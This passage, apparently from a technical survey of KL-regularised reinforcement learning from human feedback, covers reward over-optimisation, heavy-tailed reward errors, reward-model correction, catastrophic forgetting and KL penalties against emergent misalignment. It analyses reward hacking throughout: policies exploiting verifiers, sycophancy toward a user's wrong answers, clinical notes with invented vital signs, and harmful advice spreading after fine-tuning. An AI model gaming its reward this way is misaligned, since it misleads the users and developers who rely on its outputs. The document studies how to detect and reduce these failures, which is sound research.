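Suppose the proxy reward is r = v + ε, where v is a response's true quality and ε is the reward model's error. Under the reference, let v and ε be independent Gaussians with variances σ_v² and σ_ε². Since exp(λr) = exp(λv) exp(λε), the tilt acts on each separately and they stay independent. A linear tilt shifts a Gaussian's mean by λ times its variance, so

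gain in true quality = λσ_v²

gain in proxy reward = λ(σ_v² + σ_ε²)

Lowering the temperature still improves responses, but the proxy rises by λσ_ε² more than quality does, and this gap grows as the temperature falls. If both variances are 1, quality rises by 1 and the proxy by 2 at β = 1, with a divergence of 1 nat. At β = 0.2, the gains are 5 and 10, and the divergence is 25 nats. In terms of the divergence, the true gain is ρσ_v√(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and quality.

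The temperature should be higher when the proxy is noisy. The best estimate of quality from the proxy is ρ²r plus a constant, and tilting by that estimate at β is the same as tilting by r at β/ρ². If quality and noise have equal variances, ρ² is 1/2, so the temperature should double. Suppose a developer would accept one nat of KL divergence from the reference for one unit of quality. Tilting by the raw proxy at β = 1 raises quality by 1 unit and adds 1 nat of divergence, which is no better than leaving the model alone. At β = 2, it raises quality by 0.5 units and adds only 0.25 nats.

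If v and ε are independent and Z is finite, lowering the temperature can't reduce the best policy's average quality, even when v and ε aren't Gaussian. By the covariance formula, average quality changes with λ at the rate Cov(v, r) under the tilted policy. When v and ε are independent, this is the variance of v, which is never negative. Independent errors can still add divergence without improving quality.

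### Over-optimisation curves

Experiments have found that quality does fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score first rose like the square root of the divergence, as the Gaussian formula predicts, but then declined, which the formula does not predict.

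Under exact tilting, average quality declines only if quality and proxy reward become negatively correlated under the tilted policy. One rare exploit is enough to cause this. For example, the four responses from earlier, A to D, could keep their proxy rewards of 0 to 3 but have true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 0, so that D is worthless despite having the highest proxy reward.

| β | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL from reference |
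|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 0.62 | 1.74 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 1.64 |
| 0.2 | 2.94 | 0.12 | 4.25 |

At first the tilt mostly moves probability from A to B and C, which are better. Later it moves probability from C to D. Quality peaks near β = 0.62 and ends below that of the reference policy, while the proxy rises throughout.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also attribute the decline Gao and colleagues reported to dependence between error and quality, though they say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had more extreme errors than the open ones they tested. They add that some conditions weaker than independence seem sufficient but aren't, though others might be. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is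 zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise quality without limit. They give the limiting quality as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. The average of exp(λr) is then infinite for every positive λ, so Z is infinite at every temperature and the penalised objective has no best policy.

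*Catastrophic Goodhart* illustrates the problem by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, and scaling down all other probabilities to compensate. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score above t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p_t), where p_t is the original probability of exceeding t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/p_t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

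Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, which makes the average reward 1.5. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the raised probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t as the threshold t increases, the average grows without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

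This barely improves true quality if the distribution of quality has a light tail. When quality is Gaussian, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most 0.024 standard deviations. The policy is almost indistinguishable from the reference, except that it very occasionally produces an output with an enormous, mistaken score.

The theorem assumes a proxy with a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference, deterministic transitions, and a reward that depends only on the finished text. It doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. But it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and his co-authors think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together in training, which could still improve quality. They are more pessimistic when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the divergence is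 fixed, a policy can make its exploits more severe by giving up quality, and when the average reward is already large, it loses less this way than by making exploits rarer. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

The paper gives the opposite result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as β goes to zero. This holds for error tails that fall faster than any exponential, as Gaussian tails do, but it can fail for exponential tails, which the paper's definition of "light" admits. For example, if the error has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and quality is Gaussian with variance 1, the average error under the tilted policy is 1/(1 − λ). At β = 1.1, average error has risen from 1 to 11, while average quality has risen by only 0.91. At β = 1 and below, Z is infinite and there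 is no optimum.

### How far bounded rewards escape

An upper limit on rewards or on response length keeps Z finite, so the optimum exists. But a limit on the reward helps in practice only if it is small relative to β. An exploit that has reference probability q and scores R above typical responses becomes more likely than them under the optimal policy once R exceeds β log(1/q). With R = 3 and β = 0.1, this happens even if the exploit's reference probability is only one in 10¹³.

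Pass-or-fail rewards are safer in one respect, because tilting leaves the relative probabilities of passing responses unchanged. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and another 1% of its answers are wrong but pass. At low temperatures, the tilted policy is correct about 91% of the time and exploits the verifier about 9% of the time. On a hard prompt, where only 0.1% of the reference policy's answers are correct and 1% are still wrong but pass, the tilted policy is correct only about 9% of the time and exploits the verifier about 91% of the time.

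Clipping a reward can introduce a new error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. An agent trained on clipped profits has no incentive to distinguish between gains, or between losses, that exceed the limit.

The paper's measurements suggest that reward models of its time had light tails. The Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings also found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best string it found 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't show that errors are independent of quality. A reward model can also be exploited without a heavy tail, as in the four-response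 example.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

If errors come from limited training data, more comparisons should allow a larger departure from the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much larger. In their model every response has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ. M pairwise comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no reason to prefer any other response. The gain is therefore no better than picking the best of about 2pM random draws, and the divergence limits it separately:

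gain ≤ σ √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

They also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this bound, so a sensible divergence budget grows like log(pM).

To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed language model. They weighted each response by exp(λr), normalised within the pool, and calculated the average gold reward and the divergence exactly. This removes the optimiser's mistakes from the comparison. For each M, they recorded the highest gold reward across the temperatures tried.

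For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.1% of the variation in this peak, compared with 98.8% for log M, 79.5% for √M and 56.4% for M. For the two larger proxies, trained on exact labels, √log M fit better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the √log M fit for the smallest proxy dropped to 94.7%, slightly below the log M fit. Best-of-n selection gave similar results. The returns to data are slow in any case, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

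The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. Its proof uses a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data, and raising the expected value of such a proxy raises the expected gold reward by the same amount. Over-optimisation comes from proxies whose predictions are more confident than their data justify. The experiment is also limited because it tilts within a pool of 8,192 responses. The divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and the pool will usually miss an exploit that the reference produces once in 100,000 responses, which policy training could find and amplify.

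### Tempering the reference as well as tilting it

Wang and colleagues keep the flawed reward but use a few true labels to decide how far to trust it. Their target is proportional to π_ref^α exp(λr), the tempered form derived earlier, and they fit both α and λ:

1. Draw several responses to each calibration prompt from the reference, and obtain their true rewards.
2. Give each response a weight proportional to exp(λr + (α − 1) log π_ref) and normalise the weights for each prompt.
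3. Adjust α and λ by gradient ascent to maximise the weighted average of the true rewards.
4. For a new prompt, sample responses from the reference and choose among them using the fitted weights.

The four responses show why the exponent can help. With α = 1, no temperature gives an average quality above 1.07. With α = 3 and λ = 5.1, quality rises to 1.52, because cubing the reference probabilities makes the rare exploit D much rarer relative to C. This policy is also further from the reference, at 1.67 nats instead of 1.08. If D were the best response, the same exponent would suppress it for being rare.

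Their most controlled experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. They paired the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, fitted α and λ on 200 questions, and tested on the other 4,041. Answers sampled from LLaVA alone were right 63.4% of the time, and its most likely answers were right 66.1% of the time. The fitted combination generally did better than either LLaVA or the reward alone. When the reward was accurate, the fit put α near zero and followed the reward. At middling accuracy, it relied more on LLaVA. Below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, λ became negative, since a reward that reliably favours wrong answers is informative. With α fixed at 1 and λ kept non-negative, which is essentially an earlier method called HedgeTune, the fit gave such a reward no weight.

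A second experiment used grade-school math problems from GSM8K and no learned reward model. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each problem. The method scored each answer by combining the log-likelihoods from all four models, using the fitted weights. The table gives accuracy when the method picks the highest-scoring answer.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best of the best-of-n baselines | Fitted weights |
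|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from a stronger model judging a weaker model's answers. When Gemma generated the answers, the fitted weight was 33.9 on Phi and about zero on Gemma itself. When Phi generated them, the method did no better than best-of-n. These results support pooling models whose errors differ, but they provide little evidence about reward hacking.

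### Choosing which outputs to label

Two global weights can't correct a mistake about one kind of response, and calibration samples from the reference may not reveal it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use the true labels to repair the reward before training, and ask which outputs experts should label. In the four-response example, eight responses drawn from the reference for labeling have an 8% chance of including D. If a label showed that D is worthless, tilting by the corrected reward would lead to C, which has a quality of 2.

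Their bound shows what a good choice must achieve. If h is the true reward, r the repaired one and ρ the distribution from which the labelled outputs come, then

J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (λ/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

J uses the true reward, and π_h and π_r are the policies tilted by h and r. The factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy between π_r and π_h to its probability under ρ. C is large if an output that ρ rarely produces could become common through training.

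Nobody knows h in advance, so they consider every reward within a certain distance of the original judge. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these rewards would give it after tilting. Normalising these maxima gives the envelope distribution, which minimises the worst-case value of C. If s is an output's probability under the judge-optimised policy, and corrections can change the reward difference between two outputs by at most S, its envelope probability is proportional to

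s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−λS))

The formula boosts rare outputs by a factor of up to exp(λS). A further limit on the variance of the corrections lowers this boost for outputs of intermediate probability. In the example at β = 0.2 with S = 3, the judge-optimised policy answers D 94% of the time and almost never answers A, while the envelope gives each response about 25%. Labels on samples from the envelope would therefore reveal that D is overrated, and would also reveal whether A is underrated.

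One can sample from the envelope by drawing from the judge-optimised model and accepting each draw with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. This becomes impractical when λS is large. In one simulation, it would have needed about 240,000 draws per accepted sample. The alternative is to train a model with a bonus for rare outputs. This worked in small problems where the result could be compared with the exact answer.

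Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes that Qwen3-4B wrote from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the notes for completeness, so it rewarded invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of expert physicians, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The researchers then trained the note-writer against the revised judge by direct preference optimisation, with three random seeds.

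| | Quality (GPT-5.6 Terra) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness (original judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Labels from the original model, 128 updates | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Labels from the envelope, 128 updates | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage but did not measurably improve quality over its level before training. After 32 updates the two sets of labels gave nearly identical results, so the flaw mattered only under stronger optimisation. The 19.8% figure is uncertain because one seed produced 26 of the 38 notes behind it.

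The second experiment applied the tilt exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, choosing between the right answer and the user's. Before tilting, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting by a judge that rewarded agreement, at β = 0.25, raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels drawn from the original model left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting all 116 distinct labels took about 450 draws from the envelope, but more than 14,000 from the original model.

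Both experiments are stronger evidence for labelling an optimised model's outputs than for using the envelope in particular. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labelling outputs drawn directly from the judge-optimised model also sufficed in both. In the clinical experiment, the two distributions were close by design, because the sampler accepted about 80% of draws, which limits their total variation distance to at most 0.2. The envelope did better in simulations where the judge overrated several rare outputs by different amounts. The theory also assumes that the true reward is near the judge, which developers usually can't check.

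Tempering takes less compute than envelope sampling because it needs no further training and can be refitted whenever the reward changes. It suits a reward that is unreliable on all outputs. If the reward is mostly right but badly wrong about a few outputs, repairing the judge is a suitable method, provided the labels include those outputs.

### Learning the reward while acting on it

Both remedies use a fixed batch of labels. A learner that receives true feedback after every action can keep correcting its estimates, and the KL penalty has a theoretical benefit in this setting. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses among k actions for T rounds and sees a noisy reward each time. The paper's algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to each action's average observed reward, with larger bonuses for actions tried less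 often, and tilts the reference policy by the result. Regret is the total shortfall in the penalised objective relative to π*.

If λ is at most √(T/k), the regret is at most of order λk log²T, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in general than order λk log T. Without a penalty, the worst-case regret grows like √(kT). The rates differ because, with the penalty, the shortfall near π* is roughly λ/2 times the variance of the error in the estimated rewards. Errors that shrink like 1/√t therefore add about 1/t to the regret in round t, and the total grows like log T. Without the penalty, the regret in each round can be proportional to the error itself, so the total can grow like √T.

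The comparison is biased towards the penalised learner, because its regret excludes the reward that π* itself gives up. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the reference chooses them equally often, and β = 1. The penalised optimum π* then picks the worse action 27% of the time. Over a million rounds it gives up about 269,000 units of reward, none of which counts as regret. Ji and colleagues note that an algorithm with logarithmic regret in this sense may not be optimal for reward alone.

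Lowering the temperature reduces that loss but weakens the guarantee, since the bound grows in proportion to λ. Once λ exceeds √(T/k), the regret is again of order √(kT), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 actions and a million rounds, this happens at β = 0.01. The analysis also assumes that the noisy rewards average to the true reward. If the feedback comes from a reward model that consistently overrates an action, the learner converges just as quickly, but to the optimum for the wrong reward.

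## How near a fine-tuned model stays to its starting behaviour

Training on a flawed reward does less damage if the model can't move far from its starting behaviour. The formula for the exact optimum limits how much more common any behaviour can become. The guarantees for a trained network are weaker and cover only the training prompts, so the rest of the evidence has to come from experiments.

### How much more common a behaviour can become

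For a given prompt, let a behaviour be any set of responses, such as all those that contain an insult, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r/β), it is at least the value of exp(r/β) at the lowest reward, so the multiplier is at most exp(R/β). A behaviour's probability is the sum of its responses' probabilities, so it also grows by at most this factor.

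The factor e^(R/β) is 2.7 when R equals β and about 22,000 when R is ten times β, which is the limit for pass-or-fail rewards at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, too large to constrain the model in practice. The optimum's divergence from the reference is also bounded. Rewards that span R have a variance of at most R²/4, so integrating the earlier formula gives KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²), a bound of 0.125 nats when R equals β.

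With pass-or-fail rewards, the multiplier also can't exceed 1/p, where p is the reference's success rate.

A network that falls short of the optimum can break these limits even as its penalised objective improves. Suppose the reference succeeds 10% of the time and gives one strange but correct response once in a million times. At β = 0.1, a trained network might give that response 63% of the time and other correct answers otherwise. Its divergence is 8.9 nats, so its objective is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, far below the maximum of 0.77 but still above the reference's 0.10. An objective at least as high as the reference's guarantees only that β times the divergence is no more than the gain in reward, so the divergence is at most R/β.

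### What a divergence says about rare behaviours

If a behaviour has probability p under the reference and q under the new policy, the divergence is at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It equals this minimum when training changes only how often the behaviour occurs. The table gives values from the formula, and from its counterpart for the other direction, for a behaviour that the reference policy produces once in a million responses.

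| New probability | Minimum KL(π‖π_ref) | Minimum KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 | 0.69 |

A divergence of 6.2 nats is enough to turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into one that occurs half the time. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for cheerful fiction would allow the same behaviour up to 76% of the time, and the 2.65 nats that Zhou and colleagues measured for Q♯ on grade-school arithmetic would allow it up to 23%. These totals are compatible with such a change but don't show that one occurred. Per-token figures can also mislead, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

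If the reference policy gives a warning in 1% of its responses and training removes the warning entirely, the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), can be as small as about 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), would be infinite. The usual penalty therefore does little to protect rare skills and safeguards.

### Other prompts, inherited faults and internal changes

The penalty is an average over training prompts. If one prompt in a thousand has a divergence of 6.2 nats and the rest have none, the average is about 0.006 nats. The average excludes prompts outside the training set, although every update changes parameters that the network also uses for them.

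Staying close to the reference also preserves its faults. By the same argument that limits growth, no behaviour's probability can shrink by more than a factor of exp(R/β). When R equals β, if the reference gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, the optimal policy gives it at least 1.8% of the time, however low the reward for that advice. If the reward scores the advice the same as good answers, tilting doesn't reduce it at all.

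The penalty compares output probabilities, and two networks with very different weights can still give every text the same probability. When a model writes out its reasoning, the penalty covers the written words but doesn't directly constrain the computation that produced them.

### Forgetting after training on a new task

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task destroys abilities that a model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether the divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For some versions they used supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example responses, and for others they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense,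 factual knowledge, instruction following and coding.

The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities as their accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot policy showed the same contrast when it learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

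To test many more settings, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many policies were equally accurate. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes, over about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. A quadratic curve in KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(π‖π_ref), the direction used in the usual penalty, 80% for total variation distance, and between 34% and 58% for three measures of weight change. For the language models, the curve in KL(π_ref‖π) explained 71%.

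Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance directly, since a correlation alone wouldn't show that distance causes forgetting. They calculated the perfectly accurate labelling nearest to the original network's predictions, then trained a network to imitate it using supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

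They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data, meaning responses the current model generates. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods that differed in whether the data were on-policy and whether training also made wrong answers less likely. The two on-policy methods changed the model less and caused less forgetting, and training against wrong answers made little difference.

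A theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues states that policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the fully successful policy nearest to the starting one, among those the network can represent. The proof assumes that each round completely refits the policy to its current correct responses, whereas ordinary policy gradient takes one small step and samples again. In the earlier example where C and D both pass, small steps drive D's probability towards zero, although the nearest successful policy gives it 10%. The policy ends about 2.4 nats from the reference, compared with 2.3 for the nearest successful policy, so it still stays close in this case even though the theorem doesn't apply. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's condition on the set of policies.

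Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap on other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured the average drop across the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The supervised data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the drop elsewhere, in percentage points.

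| Trained task (gain / drop) | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then removed the KL penalty from GRPO. Runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0 had about the same gains and drops, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason these models forgot less. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little.

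*GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from the base model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close. But Chen and colleagues say the link between divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and identified the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that its answers depended on. After two passes through the data, the model trained by reinforcement learning still relied on 72.5% of the original heads, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model. The model trained by reinforcement learning also retained more of its earlier abilities,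 even though it diverged further from the original model.

This result weakens the idea that output distance alone determines forgetting, but it doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' law, which concerns divergence on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised checkpoint, used a single model and reported no values for the divergence.

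### Does the direction of the divergence explain forgetting?

One popular explanation starts from the two directions of KL divergence. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, using samples from the target, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, using the policy's own samples.

Chen and colleagues simulated a policy that had to learn a new cluster of outputs while keeping an old one, and whether the forward or reverse KL retained more depended on the form of the policy. When the policy was a single Gaussian, the forward KL retained more, as one might expect because it heavily penalises a policy for missing part of its target. By the time the policy's overlap with the new cluster had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had dropped by 0.64 under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL. When the policy had a separate Gaussian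 for each cluster, the reverse KL retained more. Training with the reverse KL moved the new Gaussian into place and left the old one largely intact, while training with the forward KL lowered the old overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues consider the two-Gaussian policy closer to a real language model.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* turns this simulation into theorems. Let w be the share of probability that the policy gives to old behaviour. If old and new outputs don't overlap, the forward KL from purely new data is

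log(1/(1 − w)) + KL(new data‖the policy's new part)

The first term grows with w, so the best value of w is zero, even if the policy already models both parts perfectly. If a fraction of the data consists of old examples, the best value of w is that fraction. For the reverse KL, the paper uses a target that gives old behaviour a share α, and the policy that minimises the reverse KL to this target has w = α. When the old part is already correct, the pressure to change it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the clusters.

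*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that these results compare different targets as well as different directions. Both directions have their minimum at w = α if they use the mixed target, and at w = 0 if they use only new data. With enough training and a flexible enough policy, the target alone determines how much old behaviour survives. The direction still matters before the policy reaches the minimum, as Chen and colleagues' single Gaussian shows.

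The same paper analyses two methods whose targets depend on a reference policy. In both, the reference and the regularisation coefficient determine which old behaviour is kept. OAPL's target is an exponential tilt of a frozen reference, so it can keep old behaviour only to the extent that the reference still has it. TTT-Discover can lose the old behaviour entirely when its KL penalty is too weak.

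The language-model experiments also suggest that the target and the data matter more than the direction. Chen and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on correct responses that the model itself wrote at the start of each pass. This used the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it matched or beat it on the target task with little or no forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose own outputs were more like the demonstrations. On one set of difficult science questions, the supervised Qwen model outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning.

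Chen and colleagues also trained models on the correct responses of the original model, collected once at the start, and these models forgot considerably more than those trained with GRPO. A theory based only on the target doesn't explain this. It predicts very little forgetting, because the responses are samples from the filtered model, the nearest fully successful policy to the reference. A likely reason for the forgetting is that repeated training on a fixed sample moves the network towards those particular responses and away from the distribution that produced them. Consistent with this, a small learning rate reduced forgetting, but it never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

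The two-cluster model also has no prompts, whereas in the experiments the old and new tasks have different prompts. A perfect policy could change its answers to one set of prompts without changing its answers to the other. Forgetting happens because both sets share parameters, and this theory leaves out that sharing.

### Near the reference but less varied

On-policy training can protect old skills and still reduce variety. In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The teacher sees a correct demonstration, and the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each word of the student's own responses. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum when the teacher is the fixed reference and the student also has a KL penalty:

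π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( E_d[log(π_ref(y|d)/π_ref(y))] / (1 + β) )

Here d is the demonstration. This is a tilted policy whose reward is the average amount by which seeing a demonstration raises the log-probability of y. Correct responses no longer all get the same reward, because those that resemble the demonstrations get more. Suppose C is nine times as likely as D in the reference, and demonstrations raise C's log-probability by one nat more than D's. At β = 1, the odds of C against D rise from 9 to about 15, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would leave them at 9.

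In a simulation with 100 actions and two rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions for every positive β that Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried. Self-distillation always collapsed to the region that was slightly more likely at the start. They conclude that no level of KL regularisation prevents this collapse, but that can't be true of the exact optimum at very large β, because it approaches the reference. The simulated teacher also changed with the student, so its preferences could accumulate as they do with a moving reference.

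They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, with a KL penalty in every method. Self-distillation was accurate with one attempt, but further attempts solved few additional problems. It failed on graphs where some of the easy routes were broken, because it hadn't learned the alternatives. On four sets of science questions, it again beat GRPO with one attempt and gained less from extra ones. A KL penalty against the reference can't be relied on to preserve variety when the training signal favours typical answers.

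### Penalties against emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This effect can be used to test directly whether a penalty on training prompts restrains behaviour on other prompts.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Their loss was the supervised loss plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model, with the divergence calculated only on the training data. A language model then judged the answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the trained domain. The table shows how often the answers were harmful but coherent.

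| KL coefficient | Medical: general questions | Medical: trained domain | Legal: general questions | Legal: trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The harmful advice in the trained domain stands in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn. At a coefficient of 0.03, the penalty halved the spread of harmful behaviour from medical training without reducing what the model learned. The penalty therefore did more than slow learning, and its effect extended beyond the training prompts. At 0.1, it nearly eliminated the spread, but the model also learned much less of the training behaviour. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Each figure comes from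 a single run, so small differences mean little.

The penalty's effect on accuracy depended on how far the intended task was from the model's starting behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, accuracy was 0% or 1%, no better than before training. But the same penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy there was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

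They also added the penalty to GRPO on grade-school mathematics, with three random seeds. Accuracy was 66.3% before training. After training, it was 90.7% with no penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1, 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1.

The exact optima don't predict such complete failures. On the algebra task, if the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million and 0.1 × KL(π‖π_ref) is added to the supervised loss for that token, the loss is still lowest at a probability of about 68%. In the GRPO experiment, a correct answer could score up to 3.5 points more than a wrong one, which at β = 1 would multiply its odds by 33. GRPO's rescaling of rewards shrinks this gap but doesn't reverse it. Training was short in both cases, so the penalty may have slowed learning much more than it moved the optimum.

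The best alternative in these experiments was to mix in 5% ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. After medical training, this reduced harmful answers to general questions to 1.5%, and the model learned the trained behaviour as well as before. However, it produced more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did, 10.6% against 0.5%. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the protection from a KL penalty is fragile, because a little further training without it is enough for misalignment to spread.

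### Dropping the penalty in reasoning training

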